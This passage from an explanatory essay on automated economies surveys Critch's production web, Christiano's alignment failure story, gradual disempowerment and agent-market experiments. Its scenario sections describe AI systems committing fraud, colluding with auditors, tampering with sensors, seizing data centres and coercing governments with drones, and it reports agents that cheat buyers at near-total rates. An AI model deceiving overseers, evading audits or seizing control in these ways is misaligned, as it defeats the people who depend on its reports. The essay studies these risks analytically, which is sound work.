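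Identical workers also make the same mistakes. Suppose three inspectors each miss a faulty valve 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). If they are copies reading the same certificate in the same way, all three may miss it 20% of the time, in which case the second and third inspections add nothing. Anthropic saw something similar when Claudius and its AI manager shared blind spots. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that a large family of copies would think less diversely, and expected firms to build each team from different clans. A firm using AI could buy its checker from a different supplier, though this helps only if the suppliers' models fail in different ways.

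Critics also compare a giant firm run by one mind to a planned economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it is local, temporary and hard to put into words. The AI company Thinking Machines used his argument in July 2026 against gathering knowledge for "a centralized intelligence", in a passage that DBx (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

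Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Their model has N branches, of which headquarters can follow only K. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. If the branches are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

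λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose the distributor has ten branches and α is 0.2. If headquarters can follow five of them, λ must exceed about 2.5, but if AI lets it follow all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. A coordination gain of 1.5 would therefore be enough with AI but might not be without it.

Computers have already moved some decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. But the formula applies only if local knowledge can be passed to headquarters. In the same model, when only the branch manager can hold that knowledge, it is better for her to own the branch, no matter how much information headquarters can process.

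Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* disputes that such knowledge can be transferred. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but could not list the signs, so nobody can record them all as training data. Copying a worker partly answers this objection, because a firm can put a copy in every branch to meet borrowers in person. The firm then has to gather what each copy learned. Hanson's firms cannot do this by merging ems, and Patel's can only if merging works, so the objection is more serious for Hanson's.

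Better merging would not answer Cosmos Institute's other argument, that competition creates some new knowledge. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the company learned otherwise only by launching the Walkman in 1979. Patel largely accepts this point. He thinks easier coordination will make firms much bigger, but that a firm which absorbed the whole economy would lose the profits and losses that show whether its plans are good. IMF (2025) describes a similar problem for Soviet planners, who could manage standardised production but had no benchmarks for judging their factories when technology was uncertain. A company staffed by copies of one worker could probably take routine valve orders for the whole country, but to find out whether it was choosing the right valves, it would still need competitors that chose differently and customers who could switch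 to them.

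## When AI-run companies trade mainly with one another

The risk of losing customers makes a company serve people only if those customers are people or sell to people. At Stage 5, where automated companies buy from one another, each company would still have to satisfy its customers, but together they might make very little that any person wanted. Scott Alexander described an economy like this in 2016, and in 2021 Andrew Critch described in more detail how one, which he called a "production web", could form.

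### The battery company

In *Ascended Economy*, Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes that technology improves people's lives. The workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but at every point the money goes to somebody who wants it for something else.

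The company then replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each change raises profits, so shareholders have no reason to object. Later a software-run investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between similar companies. If banks, mines and builders all changed this way, the economy could keep growing by every usual measure. Alexander called the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

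He also gave reasons to doubt it. The first companies had to sell to people, because nobody else could buy. The next ones sold to those companies, so every supplier in the chain ultimately serves human demand. Ownership also leads back to people, since somebody must own the fund that owns the battery company. Hardly anyone would pay to set up a loop of companies that served nobody. A rich donor could set up a company with its own purpose, such as paying for mathematical research, but it would influence the economy only in proportion to its money.

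Alexander therefore thought that people would drop out only by accident. One possible accident is drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each aims for something slightly different from what the next one needs, the mine's work may end up having little to do with what the customer wants. He mentioned people considering floating platforms halfway between New York and London to profit from the tiny delay in signals between the two markets, and he wasn't sure which human need that served.

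The other accident is a loop that nobody intended. Two pricing programs once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Suppose one program always sets its price 30% above its rival's, and the rival always sets its price 1% below the first's. Each round raises the price by about 29%, so a $50 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds, though nobody would buy it at that price.

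Alexander did not expect an ascended economy to happen. He thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before an economy had time to form around automated companies.

### Two firms that need only each other

A loop that makes goods is harder to sustain than one that only sets prices, because it needs materials. Alexander imagined one firm that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to make steel, each accepting the other's product as payment. Economists can use input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed to show how much each industry uses of every other industry's products, to check whether such a pair could survive without outside suppliers. A group of industries that meets the Hawkins–Simon condition, which David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published in 1949, can replace everything it uses up and have something left over.

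Take some invented numbers. Building one robot uses up 2 tonnes of steel and a tenth of a robot. Making one tonne of steel uses up 0.3 of a robot and no steel. For two products, each of which uses up less than one unit of itself, the condition is

(1 − robots per robot) × (1 − steel per tonne of steel) > steel per robot × robots per tonne of steel

The left side is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right side is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the pair passes. Making a new robot uses up 0.1 of a robot directly and another 0.6 for its steel, which leaves 0.3 of a robot.

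If the firms put everything back into production, both outputs can grow by up to about 21% a period. Starting with 100 robots and 242 tonnes of steel, they use all the steel and 12 of the robots to build 121 new ones, while the other 88 make 293 tonnes of steel. The next period starts with 21% more of both. If making a tonne of steel used up 0.5 of a robot, building a new robot would use up 1.1 robots, including those used to make its steel, and output would shrink by about 5% a period. Trade between the two firms could not reverse this decline, but better steel-making would.

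Real firms also need electricity, chips, land and repairs, and a closed loop has to supply all of them. If each tonne of steel took an hour of a human electrician's time, the loop could grow only until it used all the hours electricians had available. Passing the test doesn't mean anyone would build the loop, so Alexander's doubts about motive remain.

The spare robots could go to people instead. If people take one new robot in ten, growth falls from 21% to about 14% a period. If they instead take ten of the first hundred robots and ten in every later period, growth starts at about 14% and climbs back towards 21%, and the loop ends up roughly two-thirds as large as one that gives people nothing. Serving people whose needs stay the same makes the loop smaller but hardly affects its long-run growth.

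### The production web, version by version

Critch gives competition as the motive that Alexander could not find. The first version of his story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with "management assistants", programs that study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff by itself and even settle staff disputes. Companies that stick to human decisions fall behind.

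The most automated companies respond fastest and can negotiate more deals at once, so they increasingly trade with one another. The network begins in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It grows to include factories whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. One company in the network develops AI engineers, which improve the management software. Within a few years, most of the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

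People do well at first because goods are very cheap. Each company's goal is roughly to produce as much as possible in its own industry, though the actual goal is encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can interpret. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their payments. Courts can't do much because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Production then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

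The other three versions change who does what and when.

| Version | What changes | What stops people from stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers, then engineers and other workers | Payments in digital currencies leave auditors no trail |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers, then decides what to build | The same |
| Banks adapt | Some banks automate, and governments demand regular reports on how spending benefits society | Countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind |
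| Fast version | Software organisations that never had staff arrange deals between companies | Free houses, favourable news and eventually armed drones |

In the version where banks adapt, some citizens ask their governments to shut the network down. The governments don't, because they find that it would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Neither this version nor the first two gives dates.

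In the fast version of the story, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency on day 1 and releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on software and make agreements through self-executing contracts. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many of them can predict how human institutions will behave. Some of them then leak true information through anonymous news sites to make companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

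In the second half of the year, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market builds free houses with robots and about 100,000 carpenters. It also gives cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise complain about falling house prices. Early in year two, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, helped by visits from armed drones. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch notes the resemblance to Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac".

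This version skips Stages 1 to 3 because a DAO has no employees to replace. It still depends on human companies and carpenters for most of the first year, until robots can do the building. The pace after that depends on one assumption, that each factory produces five more every day. Without shortages, a single factory would become about 60 million in ten days (6^10), while the robot and steel firms would need 94 periods to grow as much. Critch takes no position on how fast the story could really go.

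### Why it may not matter who goes first

Critch calls the common thread in these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend not to go.

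In the production web, competition drives companies to keep automating. If one bank refuses to automate, companies move their money to one that has. If managers keep their jobs for a few more years, software replaces the engineers in the meantime. Critch concludes that making one AI system safe, or shutting down one company, might not change the outcome.

He applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people watch the screens, with public orders to retaliate if the screens show an attack. A false alarm destroys everyone in both versions, because each country relies on the threat of massive retaliation. Adding people changes nothing if they can only follow the signal. The human officers who sign documents for Cotton-Barratt's automated companies are in a similar position.

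Critch wants people to give each AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and to reduce competitive pressure enough that companies can be careful. He admits that somebody would first have to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry. He also thinks some processes of this kind are good, such as a market in which private regulators compete to manage AI risks.

His four versions don't prove that the outcome is robust, since he wrote all four and gave them the same ending. They vary the order of automation and the behaviour of banks, which he argues don't matter. A harder test would vary something that might matter, such as whether a few large countries agree to enforce the same rules, or whether owners insist on taking a fixed income from their companies. The first three versions also require governments to keep failing for years as the evidence accumulates.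 The fast version requires much less government failure but assumes much more of the technology.

### What happens to the profits

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the second possibility in the comments on Critch's post. He accepted that competition would push every company to automate, but asked why it would make them stop serving their owners. An automated company that did what its shareholders wanted would also replace its staff, join the trading network and reinvest nearly everything. It would differ from Critch's companies only in what it eventually did with the proceeds.

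Christiano argued that serving people would be cheap. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% of income and another owner reinvests only 95%, the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the fall is smaller, at about 31% (1 − 10,000^(−0.04/0.99)). The robot and steel loop gives a similar result when people take a fixed number of robots. Christiano added that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

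Critch replied that boards would give up oversight for speed. At first the AI chief executive meets regularly with the directors, who correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop checking with them. It warns that it will then follow their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to slow down too, but the boards can't agree on how, and competition law limits the agreements they could make.

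This partly answers the question by showing how careful directors could lose control of a company without any AI system rebelling. It doesn't explain why the software would serve them badly once the meetings stopped. Christiano said it is a central example of misalignment when software keeps a board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. In his view, the story is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned, and the most direct remedy is to fix those systems.

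The two were partly using "alignment" differently. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree, and warned that it is unsafe to treat something very close to 1 as exactly 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. As with the distributor's 20-step orders, deviations compound like this only if nobody corrects them along the way.

Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about how hard the board's checks would become. If a small team could always check the software in a couple of days, companies would skip the check only because of competition, and a rule requiring every company to do it would solve the problem. If checking took as much work as building the system, such a rule would achieve little, and companies would need software that served them well without being checked. The commenter guessed that Critch expected checks to stay easy and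 Christiano expected them to get much harder. Human code review already slows Anthropic down, but that alone doesn't show which of them is right.

Christiano also assumed that companies serve their shareholders to begin with, but a third commenter disputed this. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own. An AI chief executive that pursued the share price perfectly could therefore harm shareholders from the start.

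### When boards or countries fail to agree

Critch's second answer was about bargaining, which he thought AI researchers were neglecting. In his example, two cultures want to preserve human values, but a group inside one of them comes to care only about efficiency. That group's companies grow faster. People elsewhere who want more influence find it easiest to invest in those companies or copy them, and the other culture then lets a similar group grow so that it can keep up.

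Christiano asked why the efficient group would pull ahead, since people with other values can reinvest their profits too. He also asked what cooperation between American and Chinese manufacturers would look like if it were strong enough to overwhelm both countries. He argued that an American firm that gave its best methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition would eliminate it. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He gave no example of cooperation strong enough to overwhelm a country, so this part of his case remained a conjecture, though he said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later post.

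His narrower point, that obedient systems can produce a result nobody wants, was more convincing. If two AI systems each give a little weight to controlling resources, their best responses to each other may be to grab as much as they can, even when both owners would prefer restraint. But another commenter asked why the AI chief executives would not notice this and propose a deal to the other companies. An AI that can run a company can probably also negotiate such a deal.

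Carl Shulman doubted that competing boards could bring about a catastrophe if the AI systems were honest with the people they worked for. He argued that governments with honest AI advisers would learn that unregulated competition was likely to kill their own leaders along with everyone else. A handful of these governments could force a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world output of more than $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. Shulman compared the governments' motive to what has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

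His reply works better against the version with thousands of competing boards than against a race between great powers. He accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought it unlikely. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would loosen their control over AI this century until people died out, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

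### The story with new goals

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is responsible for them. They put it among the risks that nobody in particular is responsible for, alongside the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together erased more than $1 trillion from the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse that damage.

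In the new version, the companies pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status instead of producing as much as possible. The software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders. This helps answer Christiano's question about where the goal of production came from, since nobody has to choose the companies' goals. But the goals don't include paying shareholders, so the new version still doesn't explain how the owners lose their claim to the profits.

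Critch and Russell also distinguish two ways that competition leads to a closed loop of AI-run companies. It pushes each company to automate its own work, and it pushes automated companies to prefer one another as trading partners. At the valve distributor, the second pressure could be stronger. Suppose an order passes through five firms, and at each one a person takes a day to approve it. The order takes five days. If four of the firms automate their approvals, it takes one day, nearly all of it spent waiting for the fifth firm. The other four would then gain more by replacing that supplier than by speeding up their own work.

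The ending is less certain too. People have to decide when and how to physically stop the companies. In the best case, they succeed but still endure decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. In the worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before organising a defence.

Critch and Russell use the oil industry, which people built and now find hard even to regulate, to explain why people might not act sooner. They suggest that companies file auditable reports on their use of computing power, as they already do for their finances. Somebody would also have to watch how automated companies interact around the world, because an audit of any one company could miss patterns across companies.

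### A web in which every machine is at fault

Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on 7 April 2021. He described it as a story in which alignment is somewhat harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse. Its economy looks much like Critch's. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and new industrial centres grow up in places where few people live.

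Soon people can't judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results. Early AI systems exploit this. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report income that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by penalising any system whose results later turn out to be false, and they add more cameras, audits and audits of the auditors.

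These measures work for years, and life improves. But the machines are still trying to make sure that nothing looks wrong, and they build and run a growing share of the equipment that would show a problem. AI watchdogs can produce a frightening explanation of anything, so people stop listening to them. Eventually machines tamper with the sensors and seize the data centres. The reports still show no problems while people die or lose all power.

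In Critch's story, the boiler maker's software buys the sticking valves to save money, and nobody still has the power to object. In Christiano's, the software stops buying them once it learns that explosions bring penalties. Much later, it might find that preventing reports of explosions avoids the penalties just as well. A rule against racing could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

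Christiano guessed that going from a slightly strange economy to the end would take between 3 and 30 years, and centred his story on about 3. He thought a slower version would be much less dangerous because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubted that society would be as competent as in his story, and thought it just as likely that fraud and theft by AI systems would cause chaos much earlier.

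### AI agents in experimental markets

Some researchers have begun to test how AI agents trade, but not yet in a loop where each agent's product is another's raw material. The tests are most relevant to Critch's assumption that automated companies would be better at making deals.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic economic experiments with large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) instead of people. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out prices at the same time and trade whenever their prices match. Suppose three buyers value a valve at $90, $70 and $50, and supplying one costs three sellers $40, $60 and $80. The largest possible combined gain is $60, which occurs when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If the $90 buyer instead trades with the $80 seller and the $70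 buyer with the $40 seller, the combined gain is only $40.

Human markets usually move towards the best outcome. The AI agents reached it more slowly or not at all, so their trades created less value. Their behaviour also varied a lot between model families, and between buyers and sellers. This is evidence against the idea that automated companies would quickly build an efficient network, at least with the models tested. A network could still form, because companies might trade with one another for speed even if the deals were worse.

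In experiments on *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source platform for studying agent economies, agents running on different models differed in how well they handled messy search results and resisted manipulation. These gaps widened as the market became more complex. A company with a weaker model might therefore repeatedly lose out on deals, as some people did in Anthropic's marketplace without noticing.

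*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closest to testing the valve problem. It covers markets in which an expert seller, such as a mechanic, knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A dishonest expert can supply too little or charge for too much. Expert agents that were told to pursue their own interest, or were given no objective, committed fraud at high rates, often close to 100%. Human experts also cheat a good deal, but the agents' fraud rates were either near 0% or near 100%, depending on the objective. Agents that had to care about others' payoffs produced by far the most efficient markets.

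That result favours Christiano, since changing the goals of individual agents changed the outcome. Another favours Critch, since a single seller got a much larger share of trade than in human markets, whatever the agents' objective. Prices were also lower in most conditions, at roughly 2.7 to 4.7 in the experiment's currency, compared with about 5.2 to 5.8 in a 2011 study of people. Buyers almost always did much better than sellers, even when the sellers were cheating. An automated boiler maker could therefore buy valves cheaply from a dominant supplier and still not get the ones it needed.

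Human markets of this kind work much better when buyers can verify what the seller supplied, but verification did not consistently help among the AI agents. A rule that every valve must come with a test certificate might therefore help less among automated companies than among people.

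## When the economy no longer depends on people

Companies could stop serving people without ever forming a closed loop. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this would happen as companies came to need people less as workers and as customers. The argument applies even if a company's human directors and shareholders keep every legal power.

### Why companies serve people now

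Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. In the United States, about 60% of it pays for labour, and about 70% of it is consumer spending. Much of the money is counted in both figures because workers spend their wages. The valve distributor pays its packers, the packers buy groceries, and the grocer heats its shops with boilers that need valves. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate how much the economy depends on people because nobody has ever seen one that doesn't.

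Consumer spending doesn't depend entirely on wages, though. Even if workers spent everything they earned, other sources such as pensions, dividends, state benefits or borrowing would have to fund consumer spending worth a tenth of GDP. A person who does no work can still be a customer if she has another income. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over where that income would come from.

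### Four pressures

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on companies to replace people. One is competition, as in Critch's story, where companies that wait for human decisions fall behind. Another is that companies can copy AI workers but must train each person, so investors prefer companies that can grow without hiring.

The law also favours replacement, because it regulates workers much more than it regulates AI. Employing a packer involves a minimum wage, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax. A machine that works no faster and costs as much as the packer's take-home pay can still be cheaper for the company once taxes, contributions and safety costs are included.

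The last pressure may start before AI can do the job. Suppose a nineteen-year-old is deciding whether to spend four years learning to test valves, and the distributor is deciding whether to pay for the course. If both expect AI to test valves within five years, neither will go ahead. Five years later there are few trained testers, and the distributor has to use AI even if it does the job badly. Owen McGrann's essay *The Dead Economy Theory* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which junior engineers who relied on AI coding agents were not much faster at finishing tasks and understood their work less. The experiment shows people losing skills by using AI, but it doesn't show that expecting AI has the same effect.

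Wages may not give much warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. While people still do the few things that AI can't, each hour of their work supports much more output and earns more. Several years of rising pay would therefore be consistent with a later collapse.

### Two households

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

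Suppose a couple have both lost their jobs, one as the distributor's buyer and the other as one of its van drivers. A state payment and a few shares give them twice their old income, while the economy has grown tenfold. If every household is in the same position, consumer spending has fallen from 70% of GDP to 14%. The couple have a better house and better medicine than before. But they can no longer strike, and a consumer boycott now threatens 14% of sales instead of 70%. Most companies earn their money elsewhere, perhaps by building computers for purposes that no person understands.

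Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because people can no longer direct the economy towards ends they choose. Somebody who cares only about living standards could reasonably call it a success.

In the absolute version, the couple receive $40,000 a year and used to spend $25,000 of it on rent, food and heating. AI companies want the land and electricity needed to provide these, and they bid until the same necessities cost $75,000 a year. Films, games and conversation with AI companions cost almost nothing, but the couple can't heat their home. Eventually some necessities may no longer be sold, because a warehouse that used to store flour earns more by storing machine parts.

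A bigger economy can produce more medicine but not more land. If households and companies spend the same proportion of their money on land, then when households' share of total spending falls from 70% to 14%, their share of land does too. Whether they go hungry then depends on how much land they need for food and housing, and on whether the law reserves any for them.

### Why people might not resist

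People could use politics to protect their place in the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures to weaken people's influence over politics and culture. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for policing depends less on its citizens, as some oil states already do. Companies can also spend their gains on lobbying, as tobacco firms did for decades.

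Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, which became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

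### Rudolf Laine's two futures

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, has described two such futures under the name L Rudolf L. His short story *A Disneyland Without Children* is named after philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a technologically advanced society with nobody left to benefit from it. Two astronauts reach a planet covered in factories. Machines build cars that nobody drives, move clothes between warehouses until other machines recycle them, and make endless purple plush toys. In a cave, the astronauts find a skeleton and a recording of the planet's last headlines.

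| What the headlines report | Stage |
|---|---|
| AI handles routine writing, and most chief executives use it for emails | 1 to 2 |
| A website design agency becomes the first fully automated company | 4 |
| A chief executive resigns because the job is pointless, and another company's board replaces all its managers with AI | 3 |
| A government falls in a revolution, and the automated trains keep running | Approaching 5 |
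| Companies close services for people because AI customers pay more | 5 |
| The last speaker is immensely rich on paper and starving | 6 in effect |

As in Cotton-Barratt's history, the first company without employees appears before AI management has spread. The story shows relative and absolute disempowerment at the same time. One headline mentions unverified reports of mass starvation in one place, which experts blame on farming companies switching to industries that make better use of land. A later one describes record wealth, though people struggle to book train tickets. Near the end, food is short and the world's population is shrinking.

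The toys are the weakest point in the story, because a company makes a profit only if somebody pays, and no AI company has a use for a plush toy. The factories would make sense if their software pursued output for its own sake, like the companies in Critch's first version, but the headlines mostly describe companies pursuing profit. The story also doesn't explain how the speaker's fortune became worthless. He might have been outbid for food, or companies might have stopped selling it to people.

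Laine's *A History of the Future* is a deliberately specific three-part scenario covering 2025 to 2040. In a summary on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, Scott Alexander describes its AI progress as extremely slow and notes that it assumes researchers solve alignment. Regulation protects people's jobs in the story, so there is no mass unemployment or universal basic income. Companies that must employ people can't reach Stage 4, however little those people do. This could last only if the protected economies withstood competition from countries without such rules, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt they could do so for long.

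### When companies dismiss their own customers

A rival story became popular in 2026, in which companies that replace workers lose the people who bought their products, and the economy slumps. The best-known example is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an imaginary memo dated 30 June 2028 that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February. Brady (2026) names its authors as James Van Geelen, Citrini's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. They call it a scenario, not a prediction.

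In the memo, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. It saves $15 million, but its workers lose $30 million. ServiceNow, a real software company, charges clients for each employee who uses its products, so it loses revenue when clients cut staff. It responds by dismissing 15% of its own staff and buying more AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many other former office workers do the same that drivers' pay falls.

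By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its peak. Lenders who assumed that software companies' revenue was secure have taken losses, and banks worry about the mortgages of people with excellent credit records. Federal tax receipts are 12% below forecast. Congress argues over payments to displaced workers and a public stake in AI profits.

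According to the memo, white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending (what people buy beyond necessities), and a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. If the people dismissed had spent as much as the average white-collar worker and then stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5%. The rest has to come from colleagues who spend less because they fear they are next, or from layoffs falling mostly on the biggest spenders. The memo describes both, so the slump depends heavily on who loses their jobs and how much the remaining workers fear losing theirs.

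*The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), which offers a counter-scenario, reports that the memo helped trigger a sharp fall in share prices on 23 February, when IBM lost about 13%. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

### The layoff trap

McGrann tells the same story in three steps. A company replaces its workers and its profits rise. The dismissed workers spend less, and the businesses that lose those sales automate too. The first company then finds that its customers were other companies' workers.

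*The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas that McGrann summarises, explains why companies wouldn't stop even if they saw this coming. An automating company keeps all of the savings but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose 20 companies sell to one another's workers. Each can replace a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $30,000, which saves $20,000. Each worker spends $40,000 a year, spread evenly across the 20 companies, which together make $24,000 in profit on those sales. A company that dismisses one worker loses only a twentieth of that profit, $1,200, so it gains $18,800. But if all 20 dismiss a worker, each loses $24,000 in profit to save $20,000. A company that kept its worker while the other 19 dismissed theirs would lose $22,800 and save nothing.

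McGrann reports that better AI makes the trap worse, because it increases what a company gains by automating faster than its rivals. In this simple example, however, the owners would benefit if AI were much cheaper. If it cost $10,000, each company would save $40,000 and lose $24,000, so only the workers would be worse off.

### Who gets the money

The demand-collapse stories and *Gradual Disempowerment* start with the same layoffs but differ on what happens to the money once spent on wages. In the memo's example, the $30 million that workers lose becomes $15 million more for AI suppliers and $15 million more in profit. Total income hasn't changed yet, and what follows depends on how the new recipients use the money.

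| Who gets the money | What they do with it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and AI suppliers | Save most of it without funding new investment | Sales fall and the economy slumps |
| AI-run companies | Buy chips, power and one another's products | The economy grows and people's share of it shrinks |
| Owners, or the state through taxes | Spend it on themselves or pay it to households | People remain customers without being workers |

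A slump can happen only if the economy still depends on human customers, the gains go to people or companies that don't spend them, and the government doesn't make up for the lost spending. AI-run companies can replace human customers only if they control a growing share of income and have something to buy with it.

A Citrini Research memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. However, the accounts record every product as a sale or an addition to somebody's stock, and as somebody's income, so if GDP keeps rising, somebody is buying. In the memo, GDP is already falling by the middle of 2027, so Ghost GDP lasts only about a year.

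*The Dead Economy Theory* has a similar problem. In its third step, companies run out of customers, but by the end GDP may be rising in an economy that no longer needs the reader. Both can happen only if new customers have replaced the old ones, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. In *Peopleless economy?*, Malandrakis thinks an economy without people is technically possible, and he rejects the comforting idea that companies can't replace everyone because they need consumers.

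Replacing human customers quickly would be hard, though. If US consumer spending fell by 10%, GDP would fall by 7%, or about $2.1 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. In the memo, the largest data-centre builders spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. They would have to add roughly three times that to fill the gap. Money spent on imported chips wouldn't add to US GDP, and in the memo Taiwan and South Korea are the countries that prosper. Still, McGrann notes that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

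A slump could also come first and AI customers later. Citrini Research calls its cycle a feedback loop without a natural brake, because companies buy AI to cut costs and so keep buying it as sales fall. But they fund those purchases with the wages they save, so once a company has no wages left to cut, its AI budget can grow only if its sales do. The economy must then either stop automating or find customers other than wage earners.

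The two stories would look different in official statistics. GDP and consumer spending both fall in a slump, whereas in gradual disempowerment GDP rises while consumer spending and wages become a smaller part of it. In Citrini Research's scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028, which fits the early part of either story. Citrini also reports an earlier decline from 64% in 1974, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the share as stable at around 60% for over a century. They want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and to track how many major company decisions AI makes.

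### Could people live on what they own?

Somebody who owns shares in an AI company can lose her job and still have money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and their definition of relative disempowerment includes people who live comfortably on capital. They reply that owning wealth doesn't guarantee keeping power. They cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost influence to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

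Ownership also protects only people who own enough. In the Citrini memo, the gains go almost entirely to the owners of computing power and the AI laboratories' shareholders. The former product manager had a company retirement plan, but she still ends up driving for Uber.

### Could aligned AI protect them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its user's instructions. The distributor's AI might raise profits by cutting staff, while a landlord's AI finds the tenant who will pay most and a mayor's AI increases tax revenue. The former buyer could then lose her home to a data centre, even though each system did what its user wanted.

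This reply is weaker if AI systems look after their users' wider interests. The buyer's own AI could warn her early and help millions of people in her position agree on a rule. Carl Shulman similarly argued against Critch that honest AI advisers would show governments the danger in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with competition. It is unclear whether such delegates could help people reach and enforce agreements faster than companies profit from breaking them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

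### Could the state share out the gains?

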